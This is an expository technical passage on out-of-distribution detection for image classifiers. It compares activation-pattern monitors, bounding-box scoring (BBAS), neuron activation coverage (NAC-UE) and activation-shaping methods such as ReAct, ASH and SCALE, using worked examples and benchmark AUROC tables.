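With exact matching (γ = 0), the traffic-sign monitor flagged a third of the images, although the network misclassifies only 3.3% of traffic signs. Stop signs are only one of 43 classes, so the monitor probably had too few training images to store all the ordinary patterns.

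A larger γ makes warnings rarer and more reliable, but the monitor misses more errors. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of the images. Multiplying the two MNIST columns shows that the monitor caught about 69% of these errors at γ = 0 and only 16% at γ = 2.

The experiment measured errors on known classes and included no OOD dataset. Cheng and colleagues emphasize that a warning always means the training data produced no similar pattern for that class. But the traffic-sign result shows that a new pattern can easily come from a familiar kind of image.

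### Why exact matching fails with many neurons

Forty neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible on/off patterns, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Exact matching works on MNIST only because the neurons are correlated, which limits real images to a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

Looking for an exact match among stored on/off patterns stops working as layers grow. Suppose each neuron independently has a 1% chance of differing from the closest stored pattern when the network sees a new familiar image. The probability of an exact match is then 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, in a layer of 40 neurons, but only 0.6% in a layer of 512. In the larger layer, almost every image produces a new pattern, whether it is familiar or unfamiliar, so exact matching can't distinguish them.

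Real networks behave much like this. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet images through two networks and recorded a simpler pattern, the most active neuron in each layer. Each network produced 4,999 different patterns.

A tolerance of one or two neurons doesn't help much either. In the 512-neuron example, a familiar image differs from its closest stored pattern in about five neurons on average, so the tolerance γ would have to grow with the size of the layer. An alternative is to find the nearest stored pattern and use the distance to it as a graded score.

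Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, built an OOD detector that uses nearest-neighbour search over on/off patterns. They run every training image through the classifier, extract the patterns from its ReLU layers, and store them separately for each layer and class in a structure designed for fast search. The detector resembles the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun, Ming and colleagues, but it compares on/off patterns instead of activation values.

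The bits take little memory. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, add that a graphics processor can compare a new pattern with all the stored ones in parallel, so decision diagrams are unnecessary. Olber and colleagues reported high performance for their detector on seven image datasets and several architectures, and Cheng and colleagues called it state of the art.

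### What thresholding discards

A pattern records which neurons are on but nothing about how strongly. Consider two inputs whose four penultimate activations differ by a factor of ten:

| | Activations | Pattern | Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (0.2, 0, 0.5, 0.3) | 1011 | (0.5, 0.1, 0) | 44% | 1.32 |
| Input 2 | (2, 0, 5, 3) | 1011 | (5, 1, 0) | 98% | 5.02 |

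The logits are invented and assume a last layer without bias terms, so they also grow tenfold. The Hamming distance between the two patterns is 0, so a pattern detector gives both inputs the same score, regardless of which one is unfamiliar. Raising the on/off threshold to 1 would separate these two inputs, but it would not separate input 2 from an input ten times larger.

Such pairs can occur in practice. In a ReLU network without constants, multiplying every pixel value by ten multiplies every activation by ten and leaves every pattern unchanged. Real networks have constants, so the effect is only approximate, but a change in image contrast could have a similar result. Magnitudes can also carry information necessary for detection. Sun and colleagues found unusually high averages on iNaturalist photographs, which would not show up in the patterns if the same neurons were also on for ImageNet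 images.

Thresholding also exaggerates small changes and can hide large ones. A neuron whose activation drops from 0.01 to 0 adds 1 to the Hamming distance, while one whose activation rises from 1 to 10 adds nothing.

One remedy is to use more bits. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes monitors that use two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its activation falls in. This restores some information about magnitude, but Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If the intervals are coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, two intervals apart, differ in one.

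### Bounding boxes

Instead of codes, a detector can store the minimum and maximum activation of each neuron over the training data. These ranges form a box in the space of activations. If each of the four neurons in the example had ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, input 1 would lie inside the box, and input 2 would lie outside it because three of its activations would be out of range.

A single box doesn't capture how neurons vary together. In the earlier example of two correlated neurons, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both lie inside the box. Several smaller boxes can exclude (1, −1), for example if one holds the training images for which both activations are high and another holds those for which both are low. In 2020 Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed a monitor that groups each class's training images into clusters, fits a box to each cluster, and rejects any input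 outside all the boxes for its predicted class.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn this yes-or-no test into a score and extend it to convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and each set of weights produces a grid of values called a channel. Their method, BBAS, works as follows:

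1. For each monitored channel, record the fraction of positions where its value is positive, along with its minimum and maximum. Add the feature vector from the penultimate layer.
2. Divide the vectors of minima, the vectors of maxima and the feature vector by their norms.
3. Group each class's training images into clusters with similar fractions of positive positions, using about √n clusters for n images.
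4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every recorded quantity.
5. For a new image, count how many quantities fall outside each box of the predicted class, and take the smallest count. A higher count means a less familiar image.

The number of violations matters because small clusters have tight boxes. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, which form about 70 clusters of roughly 71 images each. If a new image came from the same distribution as the cluster, each of its values would have a 2/72 chance of being lower or higher than all 71 stored values. An ordinary image would therefore have about 14 violations across the 512 penultimate features, and a yes-or-no test would reject it. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images, which gives clusters of about 23 images and about 43 violations. This probably helps explain why adding clusters slightly reduced near-OOD AUROC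 on CIFAR-100 but raised it on CIFAR-10.

A second version computes the count for every class and averages the counts, weighted by the classifier's softmax probabilities. These are the AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmarks, with ResNet classifiers:

| Benchmark | Softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | Relative Mahalanobis | BBAS | BBAS, weighted over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.8% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
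| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 79.9% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.0% | 71.1% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 82.4% | 82.9% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 93.2% | 88.1% | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.2% | 90.2% | 86.4% | 91.8% | 95.1% |

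On the far sets, the weighted version beats the best of the other three detectors by 1.5 to 6 points. On the near sets, it is within half a point of the best on three benchmarks and ahead by 1.6 points on ImageNet-1K. Even there, it accepts 66% of near-OOD images at the usual threshold. Much of its advantage on ImageNet comes from the weighting, which uses the classifier's probabilities, rather than from the boxes alone.

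The weakness on near-OOD images varies by architecture. With two transformers on ImageNet-1K, the weighted version reached near-OOD AUROCs of 82.3% and 83.0%, against 80.1% and 79.0% for the best competitors, but ViM was slightly better on the far-OOD sets.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested which quantities help. Of these, the fraction of positive positions is the closest to an on/off pattern. For CIFAR-100, boxes built from this fraction alone had an AUROC of 87.2% on the far sets but only 72.1% on the near sets. Boxes built from the penultimate features alone had 83.5% on the far sets and 79.6% on the near sets. On/off information from convolutional layers seems to identify images with unfamiliar textures and shapes but is less useful for telling apart similar objects. Monitoring more of the earlier layers also raised the far-OOD result for CIFAR-100, to 90%, and lowered the near-OOD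 result, to 77%.

The paper's default choice of layers is based partly on these comparisons, which used the benchmark's test sets. This probably didn't inflate the main results much, because the default was not the best setting in any column of the layer comparison.

BBAS would fail the tenfold test, because multiplying every value in the network by ten leaves the fractions of positive positions unchanged, and dividing by the norm removes the factor from everything else. Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge that normalization makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in magnitude. Normalization may still be worthwhile, since Müller and Hein found that it improved the Mahalanobis score on almost every network they tested.

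With or without normalization, a range also treats every value between its ends as equally familiar, and a single odd training image can stretch it. For example, the neuron from the previous section with values near 0 or near 4 has a range that includes 2, a value it almost never takes. Smaller clusters can narrow such gaps, but they leave fewer images to set each boundary. Liu and colleagues' continuous coverage score instead records how often the training data produced each value.

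## Neuron activation coverage as a detection score

Neuron activation coverage (NAC) replaces each neuron's training range with a histogram, so a value that falls in a gap within the range counts as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues weight each activation by its effect on the classifier's output before building the histograms, and in their tests this weighting made a large difference.

### Computing the score

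Their detection score, NAC-UE (for "uncertainty estimation"), needs a trained classifier with K classes, one or more layers to monitor, and a sample of training images. In a convolutional layer, each channel counts as one neuron. The method has seven steps:

1. Run an image through the classifier to get the activation z_n of each monitored neuron n and the softmax probabilities p_1, …, p_K.
2. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a uniform distribution, where every class has probability 1/K, and the softmax probabilities: D = −(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/K − log K. It is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows as the prediction becomes more one-sided.
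3. For each neuron, multiply the activation by the gradient of D with respect to that activation: s_n = z_n · ∂D/∂z_n.
4. Squeeze the product into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, ẑ_n = 1/(1 + exp(−α s_n)), where α sets the steepness. The result is the neuron's activation state.
5. Do this for every image in the training sample, and count how many images put each neuron in each of M bins between 0 and 1.
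6. For a new image, find the bin that each neuron's state falls into. If that bin holds O training images, the neuron's coverage is min(O/O*, 1), where O* is the count needed for full coverage.
7. Average the coverage over the neurons of each layer, and add up the layer averages. A high total means a familiar input.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and O* is 10. For a new image, the neurons' activations fall in bins that hold 0, 3 and 50 training images. Their coverages are 0, 0.3 and 1, so the layer's score is 1.3/3, or 0.43. If a second layer scores 0.80, the total is 1.23, and the detector compares this number with its threshold.

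Because of the ceiling, a bin with 50 images counts no more than a bin with 10. Without it, the bins with the most images would dominate the average. With O* = 1, the score would depend only on which bins the training data had reached, much like the k-multisection coverage of Ma and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues define coverage more generally through a probability density:

Φ(ẑ) = min(κ(ẑ), r) / r

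Here κ is the density of the neuron's states over the training data, and r is the density that counts as full coverage. In a histogram of |X| images with bins of width h, the density is O/(|X|h). Setting r = O*/(|X|h) turns the formula into min(O/O*, 1). The two versions are equivalent only if all bins have the same width. Liu and colleagues space their bins logarithmically, so with a single O*, a wide bin reaches full coverage at a lower density than a narrow one.

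### What the activation state measures

The gradient in step 3 has a simple form. Since log p_i equals f_i − S_energy, where f_i is the logit of class i, the divergence is

D = S_energy − (f_1 + … + f_K)/K − log K

This is the energy score minus the average logit, minus a constant. The derivative of the energy score with respect to f_i is p_i, and the derivative of the average logit is 1/K, so

∂D/∂f_i = p_i − 1/K

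Liu and colleagues write this vector as p − u, where u is the uniform distribution. All its entries are zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability. When the classifier gives one class out of 1,000 a probability of 1, the entry for that class is 0.999 and every other entry is −0.001.

The chain rule then gives the product for neuron n as a sum over classes:

s_n = Σ_i z_n (∂f_i/∂z_n) (p_i − 1/K)

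The term z_n(∂f_i/∂z_n) is a common estimate of how much a neuron contributes to a logit. In the penultimate layer, the derivative ∂f_i/∂z_n is the weight W_ni, so s_n is the activation times the difference between the average of the neuron's weights weighted by the predicted probabilities and their plain average. If the classifier is confident, s_n is roughly how much the neuron raises the logit of the predicted class relative to the average logit.

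For example, consider a neuron with an activation of 2 and weights of 0.5 for cat, −0.1 for dog and 0.2 for horse. The plain average of the weights is 0.2. With α = 5, the neuron's state depends on the prediction as follows:

| Probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Weighted average of weights | s_n | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.395 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
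| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.05 |

The activation is 2 in every row, so a histogram of raw activations could not distinguish these cases. In the last row, the neuron is active even though it favours cat over the predicted class, dog. This should be rare in training images, because the network usually predicts a class when the neurons that favour it are the most active. An OOD image may activate an unusual mix of neurons and produce more of these conflicts, which is probably one reason the weighting helps.

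The state also reflects activation magnitude, which on/off patterns discard. In the earlier example, the two inputs' activations differ by a factor of ten and their confidence also differs, so the products s_n differ too. NAC can separate the inputs unless the sigmoid maps both sets of states to the ends of its range.

### Where the gradient comes from

Liu and colleagues took the divergence from a uniform distribution from GradNorm, an earlier detector. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, compute the gradient of D with respect to the last layer's weights rather than the activations. For the weight between neuron n and class i, this gradient is h_n(p_i − 1/K), where h_n is the neuron's activation in the feature vector. GradNorm adds up the absolute values, and the sum splits into two factors:

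S_GradNorm(x) = (Σ_n |h_n|) × (Σ_i |p_i − 1/K|)

GradNorm is the size of the feature vector multiplied by a measure of confidence. With a large ResNet trained on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 74.7% for the size alone, 81.7% for the confidence alone and 86.3% for their product.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, concluded from this factorization that the gradients themselves add nothing. They compared GradNorm with two scores that don't require gradients. On six pairings of small datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10), the confidence factor alone averaged 93.5%, against 90.6% for GradNorm. On ImageNet, where the feature size did help, they multiplied it by the energy score and reached 87.9%, against 86.4% for GradNorm.

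This criticism applies only partly to NAC. In the penultimate layer, NAC doesn't need backpropagation either, because the state follows directly from the activations, the weights and the probabilities. But the state contains information that GradNorm lacks. GradNorm's two factors are separate, so its score doesn't depend on which neurons are active for which predicted class. In NAC, the weights W_ni connect the two factors, so the same activation can lead to a state of 0.95 or 0.05.

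### How much of the signal is confidence

Liu and colleagues tested the three ingredients of the state separately and in combination: the activation z, the gradient of the logits with respect to z, and p − u. They used the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and averaged the results over the three far-OOD sets:

| Ingredients of the state | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 45.70% | 89.42% |
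| Logit gradient | 84.20% | 64.13% |
| p − u | 59.39% | 80.96% |
| Activation and logit gradient | 43.43% | 88.90% |
| Logit gradient and p − u | 49.29% | 87.85% |
| Activation and p − u | 44.71% | 89.47% |
| All three | 26.89% | 94.57% |

Confidence carries some signal, since p − u alone reaches 81%. Activations alone get 88% of the way from chance to the full result of 94.57%, and p − u alone gets 69% of the way. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the signals overlap, so splitting the 94.57% into shares would not be meaningful.

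Adding p − u to the activations raises the AUROC by 0.05 points, while adding it to the activations and the logit gradient together raises it by 5.7 points. This difference fits the idea that p − u selects the relevant class, so that the state measures each neuron's effect on the class the network predicts. If p − u mattered mainly as a measure of confidence, we would expect it to help in both cases.

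Replacing p with a vector that has a 1 for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere would directly test how much the degree of confidence adds, because it would keep the selected class but remove the confidence. The ablation doesn't include this version, so the size of that contribution is uncertain.

Low confidence also doesn't necessarily lower the NAC score. When the prediction is uniform, every neuron has a state of 0.5. But a ReLU neuron that is off also has a state of 0.5, whatever the prediction is. If training images often leave neurons off or nearly off, the bins around 0.5 will be full, and an image with a uniform prediction could get a high NAC score.

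On CIFAR-100, NAC-UE using the last block alone had an AUROC of only 58% on the far-OOD sets, compared with 78% for the largest softmax probability. Every neuron's state included the softmax probabilities, but the score lost most of their information about confidence.

### Which layers to monitor

A ResNet has four blocks of convolutional layers, and NAC-UE can monitor the output of each. These are the average far-OOD AUROCs for different choices:

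| Blocks monitored | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 93.21% | 58.37% | 94.57% |
| Last two | 94.35% | 85.25% | 95.05% |
| Last three | 94.46% | 86.94% | 95.23% |
| All four | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% |

The last block provides nearly all of the performance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it is only slightly better than guessing, and adding the preceding block raises the AUROC by 27 points.

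Liu and colleagues attribute some of their weaker results to low classification accuracy, which they think makes neurons less stable. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation here, because the last block works well on ImageNet, where their network is about 76% accurate, compared with about 77% for their CIFAR-100 network.

Overfitting might explain the difference. The histograms come from training images, and a small dataset such as CIFAR-100 is easy to memorize. If the network is much more confident and consistent on its training images than on new images of the same classes, the new images will also produce rare neuron states, and the detector will misclassify them as OOD. This should affect the last block most, because its states depend most directly on the class. Comparing the coverage of training images with that of ID test images would test this explanation, but the published ablations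 don't report that comparison.

The layer comparison also used only far-OOD images. Adding early layers could make NAC worse on near-OOD images, as it did for Yahiaoui and colleagues' bounding-box detector on CIFAR-100.

Adding the layer scores gives every layer the same nominal weight. Liu and colleagues also tried a weighted sum on CIFAR-10, choosing the weights by random search between 0.2 and 1. This raised the AUROC from 94.6% to 95.8% and cut the FPR95 from 18.3% to 15.8%. They say that larger weights on deeper layers often worked better. Their best weights, from the last block to the first, were 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, which only partly support this because the last block had no more weight than the first.

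### Choosing the settings

NAC-UE has three settings per layer: the steepness α, the number of bins M, and the count O* (or, equivalently, the density r). Liu and colleagues varied each of them on CIFAR-10, using only the last block:

| α | AUROC | r | AUROC | M | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.48% | 0.1 | 91.51% | 10 | 91.80% |
| 10 | 92.11% | 0.5 | 92.79% | 50 | 93.21% |
| 100 | 93.21% | 1 | 93.21% | 100 | 93.09% |
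| 500 | 86.00% | 5 | 92.17% | 500 | 91.11% |
| 1,000 | 54.69% | 50 | 90.38% | 1,000 | 89.69% |

The steepness α matters most. Suppose the products s_n for two images are 0.01 and 0.02. With α = 1, the states are 0.502 and 0.505, which probably fall in the same bin. With α = 100, they are 0.73 and 0.88. With α = 1,000, both are above 0.9999, and the histogram shows little more than the sign of s_n. A bad choice of α can therefore ruin the detector, whose AUROC is close to chance at α = 1,000.

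The ceiling matters less. If the bins were equally wide, r = 1 would mean that a bin counts as full once it holds an even share of the training images, which is 20 out of 1,000 with 50 bins. At r = 50, a bin would be full only if it held all 1,000 images, so the ceiling would have no effect and coverage would be proportional to the count. The AUROC at r = 50 is still 90.4%, so the ceiling contributes about three points.

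The number of bins is a trade-off between detail and noise. Ten bins blur the distribution, but if the sample has 1,000 images, 1,000 bins leave an average of one image per bin, so the counts are mostly noise.

The best α also varies widely between layers and networks. Liu and colleagues chose 100 for the last block on CIFAR-10, 3,000 for the last block on ImageNet, and 0.001 for the first block on CIFAR-10. With α = 0.001, even a product of 100 gives a state of only 0.525, so the early layers probably contribute fairly coarse information.

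For the first block of the ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues set O* to 5,000 but built the histograms from only 1,000 images. No bin can hold more than 1,000 images, so no neuron in this block can have a coverage above 0.2. The setting therefore acts as a weight that limits the first block to a fifth of its normal contribution.

With four layers there are twelve settings, which Liu and colleagues chose using both ID and OOD validation images, as the OpenOOD benchmark allows. Someone without OOD examples would have to guess, and the results for α suggest that guessing is risky. For example, the software library pytorch-ood includes a third-party version of NAC-UE, labeled there as AI-coded. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nac* gives the defaults as α = 100, M = 50 and O* = 50 for every layer. These are the values Liu and colleagues used for the last block on CIFAR-10, and they may work poorly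 for other layers and networks.

The same code places most bins near 0 and 1, so with 50 bins, the two in the middle together cover states from about 0.30 to 0.70. If α is too small, nearly every state falls into one of those two bins, and almost every image looks in-distribution.

### Training images and running time

NAC-UE needs few training images. For the two ResNets, Liu and colleagues used 1,000, which is 2% of the CIFAR training set and less than 0.1% of ImageNet's. In a separate test, they drew random samples of different sizes from the CIFAR training sets, five times for each size, and the detector performed about as well with 1% of the images as with all of them. The detector needed more images for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, for which they used 50,000.

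Small samples are enough because each histogram describes a single neuron and combines all the classes. A sample of 1,000 ImageNet images has only about one image per class, far too few for the class-by-class patterns and boxes of the previous section. Combining the classes also means that a state common only among cats counts as familiar when the classifier predicts a truck. Weighting by the predicted class should reduce this problem, but it doesn't remove it.

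Liu and colleagues measured running times on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and one consumer graphics card:

| Blocks monitored | Preparation | Inference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 5.4 s | 39.6 s | 94.57% |
| Last two | 6.8 s | 46.1 s | 95.05% |
| Last three | 7.8 s | 69.7 s | 95.23% |

Preparing ViM took 1,088 seconds on the same hardware, and its inference took 48.1 seconds. The difference in preparation time comes mostly from the number of training images, so NAC has an advantage if 1,000 images are enough.

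Small differences in inference time are less informative. With one block, NAC-UE was faster than GEN, which took 43.3 seconds and uses only the softmax probabilities. NAC needs those probabilities as well as a gradient and a histogram lookup, so its shorter time must come from the implementation or the measurement conditions. Comparisons between versions of NAC are more reliable. Monitoring a third block increased inference time by about half and raised the AUROC by less than 0.2 points, so two blocks seem a sensible choice for this network.

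### Ordinary neurons in unusual combinations

NAC averages scores for single neurons, so it can miss an input whose neurons are individually ordinary but jointly unusual, like the point (1, −1) in the earlier example of two correlated neurons. Suppose we copied the state of each neuron in a layer from a different, randomly chosen training image. The combination would match no real image, but its expected coverage would equal that of a training image.

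The artificial input would look safer than many real ones. Neurons tend to enter rare states together in real images, which spreads out the scores, but they are independent in the artificial input, so their deviations average out. With 512 neurons, the standard deviation of the layer's average is at most 0.5/√512, or 0.022. A threshold that rejects only the lowest 5% of real images would almost always accept the artificial input, unless the real scores varied just as little.

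Two features of NAC reduce the problem. First, the probabilities in p depend on all the neurons in the penultimate layer, so an odd combination that changes the prediction also changes the individual states. This doesn't help when the combination leaves the logits unchanged. Second, NAC uses several layers, though this helps only if some later neuron responds to the odd combination.

Averaging can also hide a small number of very unusual neurons. If 40 of the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50's last block enter states that no training image produced, and the rest have full coverage, the layer's score drops only from 1 to 0.98. A detector that multiplied the densities instead of averaging them would give this input a score of zero. It would also reject many familiar images, because a histogram built from 1,000 images has many bins that are empty by chance. Averaging reduces the effect of these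 empty bins.

Liu and colleagues cite an alternative coverage measure from software testing that considers interactions between neurons in the same layer, but they chose to describe each neuron's distribution in detail. Storing joint histograms would quickly become impractical, because two neurons with 50 bins each have 2,500 joint bins, and 2,048 neurons form about 2.1 million pairs.

### Coverage for regression

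A regression network predicts a number instead of a class, so it has no softmax probabilities to compare with a uniform distribution. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, replace the KL divergence with the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and the average output on ID data. The other steps stay the same, except that the inverse of the coverage score measures uncertainty.

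With this change, the neuron's state reflects its contribution to the output but not the degree of confidence. For a network with one output y, the distance is |y − ȳ|/σ, where ȳ is the average output and σ the standard deviation. Its derivative with respect to y is 1/σ when the prediction is above average and −1/σ when it is below, so the size of the derivative is constant. If NAC works with this distance, it can work without a confidence signal.

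Franke and colleagues trained small networks on ten tabular datasets from the standard UCI repository, and created OOD data by adding noise that moved the data points by four standard deviations on average. They compared NAC with an ensemble of ten networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network ten times with different neurons randomly switched off. Both of these methods measure uncertainty by how much the ten predictions vary. The researchers then calculated how strongly each method's uncertainty correlated with a label of 0 for ID data and 1 for OOD data. NAC had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets and was mostly comparable on the other four.

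This is fairly weak evidence for harder cases. A shift of four standard deviations is large and should push many individual neurons out of their usual states, which is the kind of change NAC detects best. Franke and colleagues also tuned NAC's settings on synthetic OOD data of the same kind, while the other two methods had no comparable settings to tune.

Franke and colleagues' second experiment used only ID data and measured how well each uncertainty score predicted the network's squared error. NAC had the lowest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten datasets. They see this as a sign that NAC responds specifically to OOD inputs. It also means that NAC is a poor guide to which predictions on familiar inputs are wrong, so detecting both unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes would require combining it with another score.

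### Comparing models instead of images

Liu and colleagues also use coverage to choose between models. NAC-ME (for "model evaluation") averages the coverage over all bins and neurons, so it measures how much of the activation range the training data fill. They hypothesised that a network with a larger covered range would remain more accurate under covariate shift, for example on sketches after training on photographs. They tested this on four datasets that each contain the same classes in several domains, training on all domains but one and evaluating the network every 300 steps. Across four architectures, the average rank correlation between NAC-ME and accuracy on the missing domain was between 41% and 66%, compared with 30% to 62% for ordinary validation accuracy. Choosing the training step by NAC-ME instead of validation accuracy improved average accuracy on the missing domain by only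 0.2 to 1.1 points. *Neural Coherence* (2025), a later work on model selection, describes this as source-only evaluation because it uses no data from the new domain. The two uses of coverage may conflict, because NAC-ME is higher for networks whose bins are mostly full, while NAC-UE relies on empty bins for OOD images to fall into.

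## Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations

Coverage methods rate how typical each neuron's state is, whereas activation shaping edits the feature vector h(x), passes the edited version through the last layer, and computes a logit-based score, usually the energy score. An edit helps if it lowers the logits of OOD images more than those of ID images, or raises them less.

Some shaping rules need training data. ReAct, for example, uses the activations of training images to set its ceiling. ASH and SCALE use only the activations of the image they are scoring, so someone who has downloaded a classifier without its training set can apply them, though both have a setting to tune.

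### Clipping large activations

ReAct replaces each penultimate activation h_n with min(h_n, c). Sun and colleagues set the ceiling c at the 90th percentile of activations on ID data, which was 1.0 for their ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Suppose a network has three penultimate neurons, each with a weight of 1 for some class, and the ceiling is 1:

| Activations | Logit | After ReAct | Logit after ReAct |
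|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6, 9) | 10.1 | (0.5, 0.6, 1) | 2.1 |
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | 2.4 | (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | 2.4 |

One neuron makes the input in the top row score as far more familiar than the other input, but with clipping the top-row input scores slightly lower.

To explain why this should separate ID from OOD images, Sun and colleagues modelled each activation as a rectified Gaussian, which is a Gaussian with its negative values replaced by zero. If the Gaussian has mean μ and standard deviation σ, clipping at c lowers the average activation by

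σφ(d) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(d)), where d = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the loss is 0.04 when σ is 0.5 and 0.20 when σ is 1, so doubling the spread makes the loss almost five times as large. In Sun and colleagues' data, OOD activations had a wider spread than in-distribution activations, and the long tail of high OOD values increases the loss further.

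The choice of ceiling matters. These are the averages over four OOD sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures):

| Percentile | Ceiling c | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 86.2% | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 90.5% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 92.4% | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 93.0% | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 89.5% | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.1% | 74.6% | 67.1% |

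Clipping only the top 1% of activations provides more than half of the improvement in AUROC. A ceiling at the 65th percentile clips the activations of ID images so much that detection is worse than without clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise instead of real OOD images.

"ReAct: Out-of-distribution Detection With Rectified Activations" suggests that batch normalization causes the high activations, because it shifts and rescales each neuron's values using the mean and variance from the training data, which may not suit OOD images. When the statistics came from a batch of iNaturalist images instead, the activations on those images looked like ID activations, and the AUROC rose to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. This isn't a fair upper bound for a detector, because it requires knowing beforehand which images are OOD. Batch normalization can't be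 the only cause, since networks with two other kinds of normalization showed similar patterns, and ReAct reduced their average FPR95 by 15 and 24 points.

However, OOD images do not always produce higher activations than ID images. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations by size and averaged the sorted values over each dataset. The largest activations were higher on OOD images than on ID images for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, as Sun and colleagues had found, but lower for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 setup, ReAct reduced the AUROC from 90.0% to 89.3%.

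### Pruning small activations

ASH (activation shaping) removes small activations instead of limiting large ones. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find the p-th percentile of an image's own activations and set everything below it to zero. They then treat the remaining activations in one of three ways:

- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
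- ASH-B replaces each of them with the same number, Q/n, where Q is the sum of all activations before pruning and n is the number that remain.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q_p is the sum of the activations that remain.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) dropped the pruning in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*. Their method, SCALE, computes the same factor exp(Q/Q_p) but multiplies every activation by it.

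Two inputs with the same total show what each rule rewards. The activations of one are fairly flat, (3, 3, 2, 2), and those of the other are peaked, (8, 1, 1, 0). Suppose that ASH and SCALE keep the top half, that ReAct has a ceiling of 3, and that all weights are 1, so the logit is the sum:

| Rule | Flat input | Logit | Peaked input | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (3, 3, 2, 2) | 10 | (8, 1, 1, 0) | 10 |
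| ReAct | (3, 3, 2, 2) | 10 | (3, 1, 1, 0) | 5 |
| ASH-P | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 6 | (8, 1, 0, 0) | 9 |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 10 | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 10 |
| ASH-S | (15.9, 15.9, 0, 0) | 31.8 | (24.3, 3.0, 0, 0) | 27.3 |
| SCALE | (15.9, 15.9, 10.6, 10.6) | 52.9 | (24.3, 3.0, 3.0, 0) | 30.4 |

The top half of the activations sums to 6 out of 10 for the flat input and 9 out of 10 for the peaked input, so the scaling factors are exp(10/6), about 5.3, and exp(10/9), about 3.0. Clipping and scaling both favour the flat input, so they help only if ID images tend to have flatter activations than OOD images. Pruning favours the peaked input. ASH-S both prunes and scales, and here the scaling slightly outweighs the pruning.

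Real weights differ between neurons, so the rules also depend on which neurons are the strongest. Djurisic and colleagues showed how much this matters by replacing the activations that survived pruning with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the activations pruned, the average AUROC on ImageNet was still 90.8%, compared with 86.2% for the energy score on unedited activations. The random numbers carry no information about the image, so only the identity of the strongest neurons can explain this result. ASH-B reached 95.1% at the same pruning level, possibly because it avoids random noise and preserves the total activation.

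The exponential in ASH-S is also important, because multiplying by Q/Q_p alone would restore the total to its value before pruning and give both inputs in the table a logit of 10. Replacing the exponential with this linear factor reduced the average AUROC from 95.1% to 92.3%.

The percentile also has to come from each image's own activations. When Djurisic and colleagues instead took one threshold from the training data, the AUROC of ASH-S fell to 87.7%. One likely reason is that an image with weak activations has few values above a fixed threshold. Its Q_p is then small and its scaling factor large, which makes the image look in-distribution.

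Djurisic and colleagues conjectured that large networks produce redundant features and that pruning cleans them up, but they considered the question open and invited other researchers to explain their results.

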